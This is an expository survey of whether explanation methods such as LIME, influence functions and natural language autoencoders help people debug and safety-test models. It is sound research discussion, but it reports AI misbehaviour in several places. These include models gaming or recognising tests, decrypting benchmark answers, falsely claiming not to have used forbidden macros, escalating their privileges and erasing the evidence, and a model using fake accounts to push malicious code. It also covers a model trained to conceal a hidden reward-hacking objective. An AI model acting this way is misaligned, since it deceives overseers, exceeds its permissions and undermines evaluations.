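Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer whose model detects arthritis in knee X-rays by relying on a hospital's tag in the image. If she caught the fault, the work might go like this:

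1. *Notice a behaviour.* The model is much less accurate at other hospitals.
2. *Form a hypothesis from an explanation.* A saliency map highlights the tag, so the model may be treating it as a sign of arthritis.
3. *Test the hypothesis by intervening.* She covers the tag on some X-rays, pastes it onto X-rays of healthy knees, and sees whether the predictions change.
4. *Change the data or the training.* She crops the tags out of the training images and trains the model again.
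5. *Test again.* She measures accuracy at other hospitals, in case the model has found another shortcut.

She needs the explanation only for the second step, and could sometimes manage without it, for example by looking through the X-rays that the model got wrong. So explanations are useful if they suggest the right cause more often or sooner than simpler methods do, but harmful if they convince her that a faulty model is sound.

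### How LIME explains one prediction

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method designed partly to expose faults like this. LIME works with any classifier because it uses only the classifier's outputs. To explain why a classifier labelled a photograph "wolf", LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies with random patches greyed out. It records the classifier's confidence in "wolf" for each copy. Then it fits a simple formula that gives each patch a weight and adds up the weights of the visible patches.

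If x is the original photograph, z an altered copy, f(z) the classifier's confidence and g(z) the formula's estimate of it, LIME looks for the weights that minimise the sum, over all the copies, of

π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original. Copies that are more like the original count for more, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls as D grows. LIME also limits how many patches can have a nonzero weight, to keep the explanation short enough to read.

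An invented photograph with only two patches shows the result.

| Visible patches | Confidence in "wolf" |
|---|---|
| Animal and snow | 0.9 |
| Snow only | 0.8 |
| Animal only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

If each patch counts as 1 when visible and 0 when grey, the formula 0.1 + 0.7 × snow + 0.1 × animal fits all four rows exactly. The formula gives the snow seven times as much weight as the animal, which should worry the developer.

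Real photographs have many more patches, so LIME can try only a sample of the combinations, and a simple sum may fit them badly. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation adds its own uncertainty. Some faults also cannot show up in patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", where no single patch is responsible.

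### Wolves, horses and newsgroup headers

In LIME's best-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, which they chose so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions, and answered the questions again.

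| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the test was easy because snow is simple to see and name, and nearly half of the students had already thought of it. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. The students also never judged a sound classifier, so the results don't show whether LIME helped them tell sound classifiers from faulty ones or just made them more suspicious.

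The same paper describes a fault that nobody planted, in a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate on posts it had not seen, but LIME showed that it relied on message-header words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was only 57.3% accurate.

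Ribeiro and colleagues then asked online workers with no training in machine learning to repair the classifier. The workers looked at explanations of ten posts and marked words that the classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes of work per final classifier, accuracy had improved on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. So even amateurs can use explanations to repair a classifier. But the study had no comparison group that chose words without LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that people in an earlier study missed the fault even after looking at many of a classifier's mistakes. A simple count of which words were most typical of each newsgroup would be a tougher comparison, and probably would have exposed "Posting" too.

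*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019), by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues, gives more convincing evidence about the cause of a fault. They explained an image classifier's outputs and found that it recognised many horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in its dataset. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when they removed the tag, and it labelled a picture of a car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto it. The explanations suggested that the tag was the cause, and these two tests showed that it affected the classifier's output.

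### Faults that the developer does not suspect

Success stories like these don't show how often explanations miss a fault, so researchers test this by planting faults on purpose. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird had a sky background and every dog had a bamboo forest. The network then sorted pictures of sky or bamboo with no animal in them with 97% accuracy, so it had learnt the backgrounds. The attribution methods they tested generally highlighted those backgrounds.

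The same methods were little use for finding wrong labels. The pixels that matter can be the same whether the label is right or wrong. When the researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures, the map for a mislabelled picture looked much like the map from a model trained on the right label, with a similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical.

The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold dog-breed classifiers, and to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend selling each one. Most noticed that the maps for the model that relied on backgrounds highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended selling that model. Participants rejected the model with wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Perhaps people would pay more attention to explanations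 in a field where they couldn't recognise a wrong answer themselves.

In these tests, the researchers knew what fault to look for. In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues examined what happens when the engineer does not know this. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images for one class. To confirm that a model had learnt this shortcut, they added the same feature to images that the model had put in other classes. They called the model faulty if it then moved more than 85% of these images to the class with the shortcut, and sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

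When the images contained the tag or the stripes, attribution maps from the faulty models highlighted them, but the methods worked poorly for the blur. Maps from sound models often highlighted the tag too, so an engineer who sees a highlighted tag still has to test whether the model relies on it. She also has no reason to choose tagged images unless she already suspects the tag.

On images without the tag, nothing in the maps pointed to it. The fault did affect the maps, though. For models that estimated age from hand X-rays, three of the four methods produced maps from faulty and sound models that were only weakly similar (0.35 to 0.39). But an engineer with one model has no other model to compare it with, and a difference between two maps would not lead her to a tag that is in neither image. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more hopeful view, that some explanations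 may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation do this.

Adebayo and colleagues also gave 200 people the quality-testing task, and warned one group about possible shortcuts. People who had no warning gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, which was lower but not a rejection. With one of the three kinds, they gave the sound model a 3 too, so they were not telling the two models apart. Only the group that had been warned and was using TCAV rated the faulty model as low as 2. TCAV estimates how much an output depends on a concept the user has defined, such as stripes, so someone has to suspect a particular shortcut before TCAV can help check for it.

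### What data scientists make of the tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted from US census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Five used the attribution tool SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input so that people can read each input's effect from a graph. The researchers had built common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. This made the model's predictions spike at 38.

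| Problem | Data scientists who identified it |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not suit a present-day model | 10 of 11 |
| Average age in place of missing values | 4 of 11 |
| Two inputs that both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary groupings of working hours | 3 of 11 |
| Three names for the same type of employer | 1 of 11 |

The low numbers are more striking because the researchers asked directly about the affected inputs, such as the relationship between age and income. The participants had a tutorial on their tool, but few could accurately describe what its graphs showed. Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Respondents tended to favour releasing the model even when they had noticed something suspicious or the researchers had shown them nonsensical explanations, although more experienced respondents did so less. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly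 available and produced graphs.

Everyone in the group of 11 worked with a tool, so the study does not show that the tools made anyone worse at finding problems. It does show that a correct graph is not enough, because most people either missed the visible spike at 38 or failed to work out what it meant.

### Recovering planted triggers

A more basic limit of attribution is that it can only explain inputs the developer already has. If a model misclassifies photographs that contain a fork, but no test photograph contains one, no saliency map will highlight a fork. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues studied methods that might overcome this limit. *Feature synthesis* starts from a chosen output and builds an image, or part of one, that pushes the model towards that output. If forks make a model label photographs "cicada", the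 image built for "cicada" might contain something that looks like a fork.

The researchers planted 12 triggers in an image classifier by altering a small share of its training data. Some triggers were small pictures, such as a smiley face that made the model answer "bullfrog". Others were objects in the scene, such as a fork. The rest were changes of style, such as an elephant-skin texture that made the model answer "ice cream".

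In the easy version of the task, 16 attribution methods were given images that contained the small pictures, and most struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector did. In the harder version, 1,000 people looked at images from feature synthesis methods and tried to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best methods, people did much better than that but still picked the right trigger less than half of the time, and no method worked on the changes of style. Showing people the images from all nine methods together gave the best results, though not by a statistically significant margin.

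Real debugging is probably harder than this, because developers don't get eight options that include the right answer. Planted triggers also tend to affect a model unusually strongly. On the other hand, the participants were not specialists, and Casper and colleagues are unsure how much failure on 12 triggers should count against a method.

### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

Developers often repair a model by changing its training data, so an explanation that identifies the responsible examples would be especially useful. The direct way to measure an example's effect is to train the model again without it:

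effect of example i = error on the test case without i − error on the test case with i

Suppose a model's error on an X-ray falls from 0.9 to 0.4 when the developer retrains it without one training image. That image made the prediction worse and may have the wrong label. Retraining a large model once for each training example would take far too long. *Influence functions*, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to this problem in 2017, estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. They calculate it from how the test case and the training example would each change the model's adjustable numbers.

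Adebayo and colleagues included this method in their 2022 tests. For a test image that contained the planted shortcut, more of the most influential training images also contained it when the model was faulty than when it was not. This would help a developer, but again only if they asked about an image with the shortcut. One common check counts how many of the most influential examples belong to the same class as the test case. A shortcut that appears in only one class raises that number, so the check can make a faulty model look sound.

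### Why Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian

Language models train on far more text than anyone can read, so developers looking for the source of a fault need a way to narrow the search. During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Anthropic's system card for the model, the report on its pre-release tests, gives an example in which someone writes in English that they are awake at 3 a.m., drinking vodka while their mother sleeps in the next room, and the model answers in Russian.

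Anthropic's researchers used an early form of the NLA to turn the model's activations into text at each point in the message. The explanations mentioned Russian before vodka, the seemingly obvious cause, came up. The explanation at "next" described the text as opening with Russian, and the one at "sitting" described broken English, "likely translated from Russian". This suggested that the model was guessing the user's native language from faint cues and answering in it.

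The researchers checked this in several ways. A sparse autoencoder they had trained separately had a feature for Russia that also became active at the word "next". When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They also examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the explanations repeatedly named the right language well before the model used it, and hardly ever named other foreign languages. NLAs sometimes invent details, but a tool that mentioned foreign languages at random would not have produced this pattern.

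Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data because the guess about the user's language was so persistent and rested on so little evidence. They thought someone might have translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs could learn to look for traces of translation and answer in the language it inferred from them. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

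The case is good evidence that explanations can help with a real fault in a leading model, but it is less complete than the horse example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report retraining the model without the faulty pairs to see whether the switching stopped, so they link the data to the behaviour only by how well the two match. It is also unclear how much time the explanations saved, because a developer who sees English prompts answered in Russian could search the training data for prompts and answers in different languages without looking inside the model.

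Another investigation shows why a first explanation needs checking. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported the results of software tools. In one test, Anthropic's researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers wondered whether the model meant to deceive. They then made an attribution graph, which estimates how a model's internal features affect one another and its output. The graph showed that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this answer had outweighed the tool's. The deception features became active only after the model had written the wrong report. A developer who stopped at the first explanation might have tried to train away an intention to deceive, when the immediate cause was that the model had relied on its own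 earlier answer.

### Are explanations better than a simple search?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared explanations with a simpler tool in one experiment. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit errors in reward models, the models that score answers during training. The training data included an invented academic paper about these errors, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. AI agents with different sets of tools then had to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour.

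Agents with NLAs could find the cause without access to the training data. Typically, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found explanations that described this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. NLAs also improved the results of agents that could search all the training data, which tended to assume that the fault came from later training and looked there. But when agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented paper, search worked well by itself and NLAs added nothing. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the paper almost immediately.

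So the explanations helped most when the agents had no data to search or were searching in the wrong place. A developer at an AI company can normally search the training data, but an outside auditor often cannot and so may gain more from the explanations. The NLAs only helped the agents connect odd behaviours to a cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

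The agents had to diagnose the fault but not repair it, as in most of the planted-fault experiments. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) acknowledges that the usefulness of explanations for debugging is still hard to measure, and that current tests may not carry over to real work. Ribeiro and colleagues did continue until they had a better model, but they had no comparison group. A stronger experiment would give two teams the same faulty model and training data, but only one team the explanations. The researchers would then measure how long each team took to produce a model that passed a test neither had seen.

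## Do explanations show testers what ordinary tests miss?

Debugging usually starts from something a model has already done wrong, but testers have to judge before release what it might do wrong later. Their main tool is the safety evaluation, which measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). The tester gives the model an input and checks whether it does the right thing.

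An ordinary test covers only the inputs that the tester tried. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000. A tester who tries 1,000 typical conversations has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). Trying 30,000 conversations reduces that chance to about 5%. But extra conversations don't help if the model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves better in tests. The tester then needs to know why the model behaved well, which the test results don't show.

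### How often models recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it writes this down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model can consider a possibility and then dismiss it, so the figure doesn't show that suspicion changed what the model did.

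Anthropic used a stricter measure on the same model. An investigator with interpretability tools examined the model's internal state in transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the evidence linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored at least 6, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

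Other companies' models recognise tests too. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Models can also recognise tests that aren't about safety. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, during a test of how well it could find obscure information online, worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

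### What recognition does to the results

Recognising a test can make a model behave better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, and in some runs added one line to the prompt to tell them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier experiments.

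Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's objective changed its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect objectives moving the rate in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. So testers cannot correct for evaluation awareness just by assuming that a model behaves somewhat worse in real use than its score suggests.

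A model may also wrongly believe that a situation is artificial. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer, who had nothing to do with the test, into approving malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replicated the evaluation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

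Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models recognising the test. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 does little to settle such questions because it barely estimates how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour.

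One way to estimate how much a model's recognition of tests improves its results is to interfere with that recognition. Anthropic did this in the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Nanda praised, by subtracting the difference between activations for a test and for real use. The model's system card reported that some misbehaviour then became more common, though generally no more common than in earlier Claude models. Recognition therefore seems to account for some of the good results, but not all. The estimate depends on subtracting the right difference, and the subtraction may disturb other things the model represents. This method also can't reveal a flaw that none of the tests would bring out.

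### Searching for a planted flaw

Researchers use *auditing games* to find out whether testers can discover flaws they have not thought of. One group plants a flaw in a model, and a second group tries to find it without being told what it is. Because the first group knows the flaw, it can score the second group's answer.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, is the best-known example. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have the hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models, and Anthropic's researchers later used this version to test NLAs. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from a harmless preference for chocolate in recipes to a dangerous aversion to advising people to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and conceal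 why. The model also showed biases that this second stage had not reinforced, which suggests that it had learnt the general objective and not just separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal it. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and did not find it. The game is good evidence that access matters but weaker evidence that explanations help, because the successful teams also had the training data, and four teams are too few to separate the effect of the explanations from that of the data.

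Outside testers have often been closer to the fourth team's position. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo Research wants outside testers to have the same access as employees.

Trenton Bricken and colleagues later had AI agents do the auditing. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, sparse autoencoders helped these agents when trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but not when trained without those documents. The autoencoders may therefore have been mainly an elaborate way to search for incriminating documents. A real audit may have no such documents to find, so testers would like a tool that works without them.

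### Turning an activation into text and back

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) is an attempt at such a tool. It consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The *activation verbaliser* reads a fixed prompt in which the researchers have replaced a placeholder's numbers with an activation, and writes a few short paragraphs about that activation. The *activation reconstructor*, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, produces an estimate of the original activation from those paragraphs alone.

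The verbaliser writes nonsense at first, because it has never received an activation from the middle of a network as input. So the researchers begin with a *warm start*. They cut ordinary texts off at random points, record the model's activation at the last word, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their instructions to Claude suggest what to answer and introduce unknown biases.

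After this, the two models train together to reduce the loss

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is an activation, z is the verbaliser's text and R(z) is the activation that the reconstructor produces from it. The reconstructor learns by ordinary error correction. The verbaliser learns by trial and error: it writes several texts for each activation, and training makes the ones that led to smaller errors more likely. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from the readable style of the warm start.

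Researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

An invented example has only two activations, with two numbers each. Their average is (0, 0).

| Activation | Rebuilt from the text | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
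| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | (−0.96, 0.28) | 0.0016 + 0.0784 = 0.08 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.24 | 1 |

The FVE is 1 − 0.24 ÷ 1 = 0.76. Perfect reconstruction would give 1, and guessing the average every time would give 0. Anthropic's NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

Two models that train together could develop a private code that works for them but misleads people. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the texts, reordered them and translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

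### What NLAs found in Anthropic's models

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran a simulation in which the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. In one run, the model did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA text for its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

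Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then looked for evaluation awareness more systematically. They sampled 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the NLA text for any point referred to a test. By this measure, the model was aware in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, although it never wrote this down. Anthropic reports 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% for conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

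Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. It was higher in evaluations than in real use. It rose when they steered the model's activations towards the idea of being in a test, and fell when they steered them away from it. When they rewrote test questions to sound realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same. For example, they turned a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a casual message from someone who had just made the compound.

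Only in the blackmail test was the NLA measure lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test. The 50 points often did not include the short passage where the model mentioned it, and the measure did not detect it even at points right next to that passage. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how often a model suspects it is being tested.

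NLAs have also suggested reasons for bad behaviour. Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a training task without macros, which are shorthand commands in code. The model used one anyway and added a line declaring that it had not. According to the NLA text, the line was meant to mislead whoever graded the work. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes how an early version of the same model found a way to give itself extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The NLA text described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. An ordinary test could catch the macro or the missing evidence, but a tester also wants to know whether the model meant to deceive anyone, which is much harder to check.

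Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested agents on the auditing game, where researchers know the answer. The agents were based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not know about the original experiment. An agent won if it established that the model knew its odd habits exploited known biases in reward models. Without access to the training data, agents with NLAs won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without NLAs won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The researchers had left the invented documents out of the NLA's training text, but the NLA started as a copy of a model trained on them.

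This is a clear improvement, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. They also had help that a real auditor might not have, because earlier work had shown which layer of this model represented reward-model biases, and the researchers used activations from near that layer. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not what connected them. The researchers also changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which they had found the old rules undervalued. They finalised the new rules before scoring all the runs, but the change probably favoured agents with NLAs.

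### Asking questions about an activation

A tester cannot choose what an NLA writes about, but can ask specific questions of an *activation oracle*, a tool Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced in December 2025. An oracle is a lightly retrained copy of the model under study. It receives an activation and a question, such as whether the model thinks it is in a test. It is trained on questions with known answers. For example, researchers record an activation while the model's prompt contains certain instructions, then ask the oracle about those instructions without showing it the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues reported that their best oracles matched or beat earlier methods based on internals in all four main tests.

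Oracles suit testers who already have a suspicion, but the question can suggest an answer. If a tester asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle's answer may be only a guess. When Claude Opus 4.6 began answering English messages in Russian, the idea that the user was Russian appeared in the NLA text without anyone asking about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought to ask.

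They also trained their own oracles, whose scores changed by up to 10% when they reworded a question slightly. When they asked one oracle why the model had given a particular answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, it produced an unrelated, made-up story about memorable brand names. The comparison is a little unfair to oracles, because these were trained on a single narrow set of questions, and Karvonen and colleagues had found that more varied training helped.

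### Identifying an activation without explaining it

NLAs also make things up, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this did not improve with training. For example, an NLA given a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general subject were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several points in a passage were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read NLA texts for recurring themes. But they could only check claims about the model's input, and these patterns may not hold for claims about its reasoning.

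Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the training goal. The reconstructor can rebuild an activation from text that identifies it, even if the text doesn't explain what the activation does in the model. For example, a text might say that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to identify the activation. If so, the NLA would score just as well without the claim about softening bad news, and replacing it with a false claim would lower the score only if the new wording led the reconstructor to a different activation. The loss measures only the difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one, so it doesn't test whether the text is true.

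Some experimental evidence supports this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites a study in which researchers started a natural language autoencoder (NLA) off with implausible claims. It rebuilt activations almost as well as a normal NLA, but judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible. Denamganaï also proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that readers will understand a text correctly. For example, if the verbaliser swapped the meanings of "honest" and "deceptive" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back, the score would stay the same but the text would mislead every human reader.

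Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use other evidence besides the reconstruction score. In one experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA text to say that even numbers led to a penalty, then had the reconstructor turn the original and edited text into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activations, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random change of the same kind. The effect was fragile and did not appear in the public version of the model, but it shows that the text was connected to something that influenced the answer.

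Šekrst and Geld accept this much, but they object to calling that something a belief, since it could equally be a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers. They raise the same objection about evaluation awareness, because a part of the model that only registers artificial wording would also respond when a test is rewritten to be more realistic. They add that independent checks are easiest for ordinary behaviour and hardest for hidden goals and strategic deception, which are what testers most want to find.

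They are right that a good reconstruction score does not make an explanation true, but a tester does not always need to know what a model believes. If a model behaves worse when it is steered away from whatever the NLA detects, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in real use. This holds whether the model believes it is being tested or only reacts to artificial wording. The objection is more serious when the NLA text is itself the evidence that the model intended to deceive, as with the false statement about macros.

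### Training for reconstruction or for auditing

If reconstruction and explanation are different, more training could improve one without the other. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Every score improved sharply during the first 100 rounds of training. By round 500, some scores, including reconstruction, were still rising, but the NLAs had become worse at revealing how the model solved mathematics problems and when a passage of prose was written. Bazzani and Mossing think the NLAs may have replaced information useful to an auditor with details that helped the reconstructor more. This is another example of Goodhart's law, and a reason for testers not to choose an NLA by its FVE.

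Bazzani and Mossing also improved the NLA so that it reads activations from many layers and from earlier points in the text. In a short final phase of training, a language model acts as a judge, rewarding true claims about the text and penalising false ones. When they used the judge throughout training instead, the NLA learnt to write vaguely. The improved version made fewer false claims and did better in most of their tests. But the judge could check only claims about the text, so this does not answer Šekrst and Geld's objection, which concerns claims about the model's reasoning.

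An NLA generates hundreds of words for every activation, so covering all of a long transcript is impractical. To reduce the computation, the researchers also tried averaging the activations over longer stretches of text. This helped to detect invented facts, which tend to fill a whole passage, but made it harder to find a secret word that appeared at only one point.

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a model to write texts that produce a given activation when the original model reads them, rather than texts that describe it. Anyone can check such a text by running the original model on it. A judge using these texts correctly identified which of ten concepts a set of numbers stood for 95.8% of the time, compared with 92.8% using NLA texts, but the difference was not significant.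 The method also found many planted trigger words, but never triggers that were three-digit codes. Testers still have to work out for themselves what the texts have in common.

### Reading activations or reading the transcript

Testers could also read what the model wrote, or ask it afterwards whether a conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that asking might measure evaluation awareness too. They prefer NLAs because a model might not answer honestly, and because the question could prompt it to notice clues it had missed at the time. But they did not compare the two methods.

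Bazzani and Mossing compared NLAs with direct questions. They asked Qwen3-8B about the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 ways they put the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA texts than when it read the original document. So the activations contained information that the model could not or would not give when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, read only the document and was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either source. Testers who have a stronger model may therefore not need an NLA for this kind of question, but testers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use.

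Denamganaï's experiment is less favourable to NLAs. For each of about 95 conversations with two small models, a generator wrote one true account and several false ones that changed only a claim or two. A language model then acted as judge and had to pick out the true account. Denamganaï measured how much each kind of evidence improved the judge's accuracy over guessing, as a share of the largest possible improvement. If guessing gave 25% accuracy and the evidence raised it to 34%, the gain would be 9 of a possible 75 percentage points, or 12%.

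The gain with NLA texts was 12% for one model and about 25% for the other, compared with between 92% and 100% with the transcripts. Answers from an activation oracle gave a gain of 19%. NLA texts were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from. This fits Šekrst and Geld's distinction between identifying and explaining.

The transcripts contained everything needed to spot the false accounts, so Denamganaï added a test that they could not settle. The model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, and the judge had to work out whether the hint caused its choice. The NLA texts never mentioned the hint, and judges learnt little from them. Bazzani and Mossing's changes did not help with a similar question either, and they suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. In Denamganaï's experiment, though,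 a linear probe found the answer in the activations. A tester who already suspects the hint would do better to train a probe. DeepMind's team reached a similar conclusion when it compared probes with sparse autoencoders.

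## Can a model's own account of its reasoning be believed?

Planting a hint that changes a model's answer, as Denamganaï did, is also the usual way to check whether a language model's own account of its reasoning is faithful. Many researchers assume that such accounts are faithful. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to make a model interpretable.

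A model can give three kinds of account. It writes a *chain of thought* before its answer, so the answer can depend on the text. An *explanation asked for afterwards* cannot affect the answer. A *report on an internal state* describes something in the model's activations, such as a concept the model is representing.

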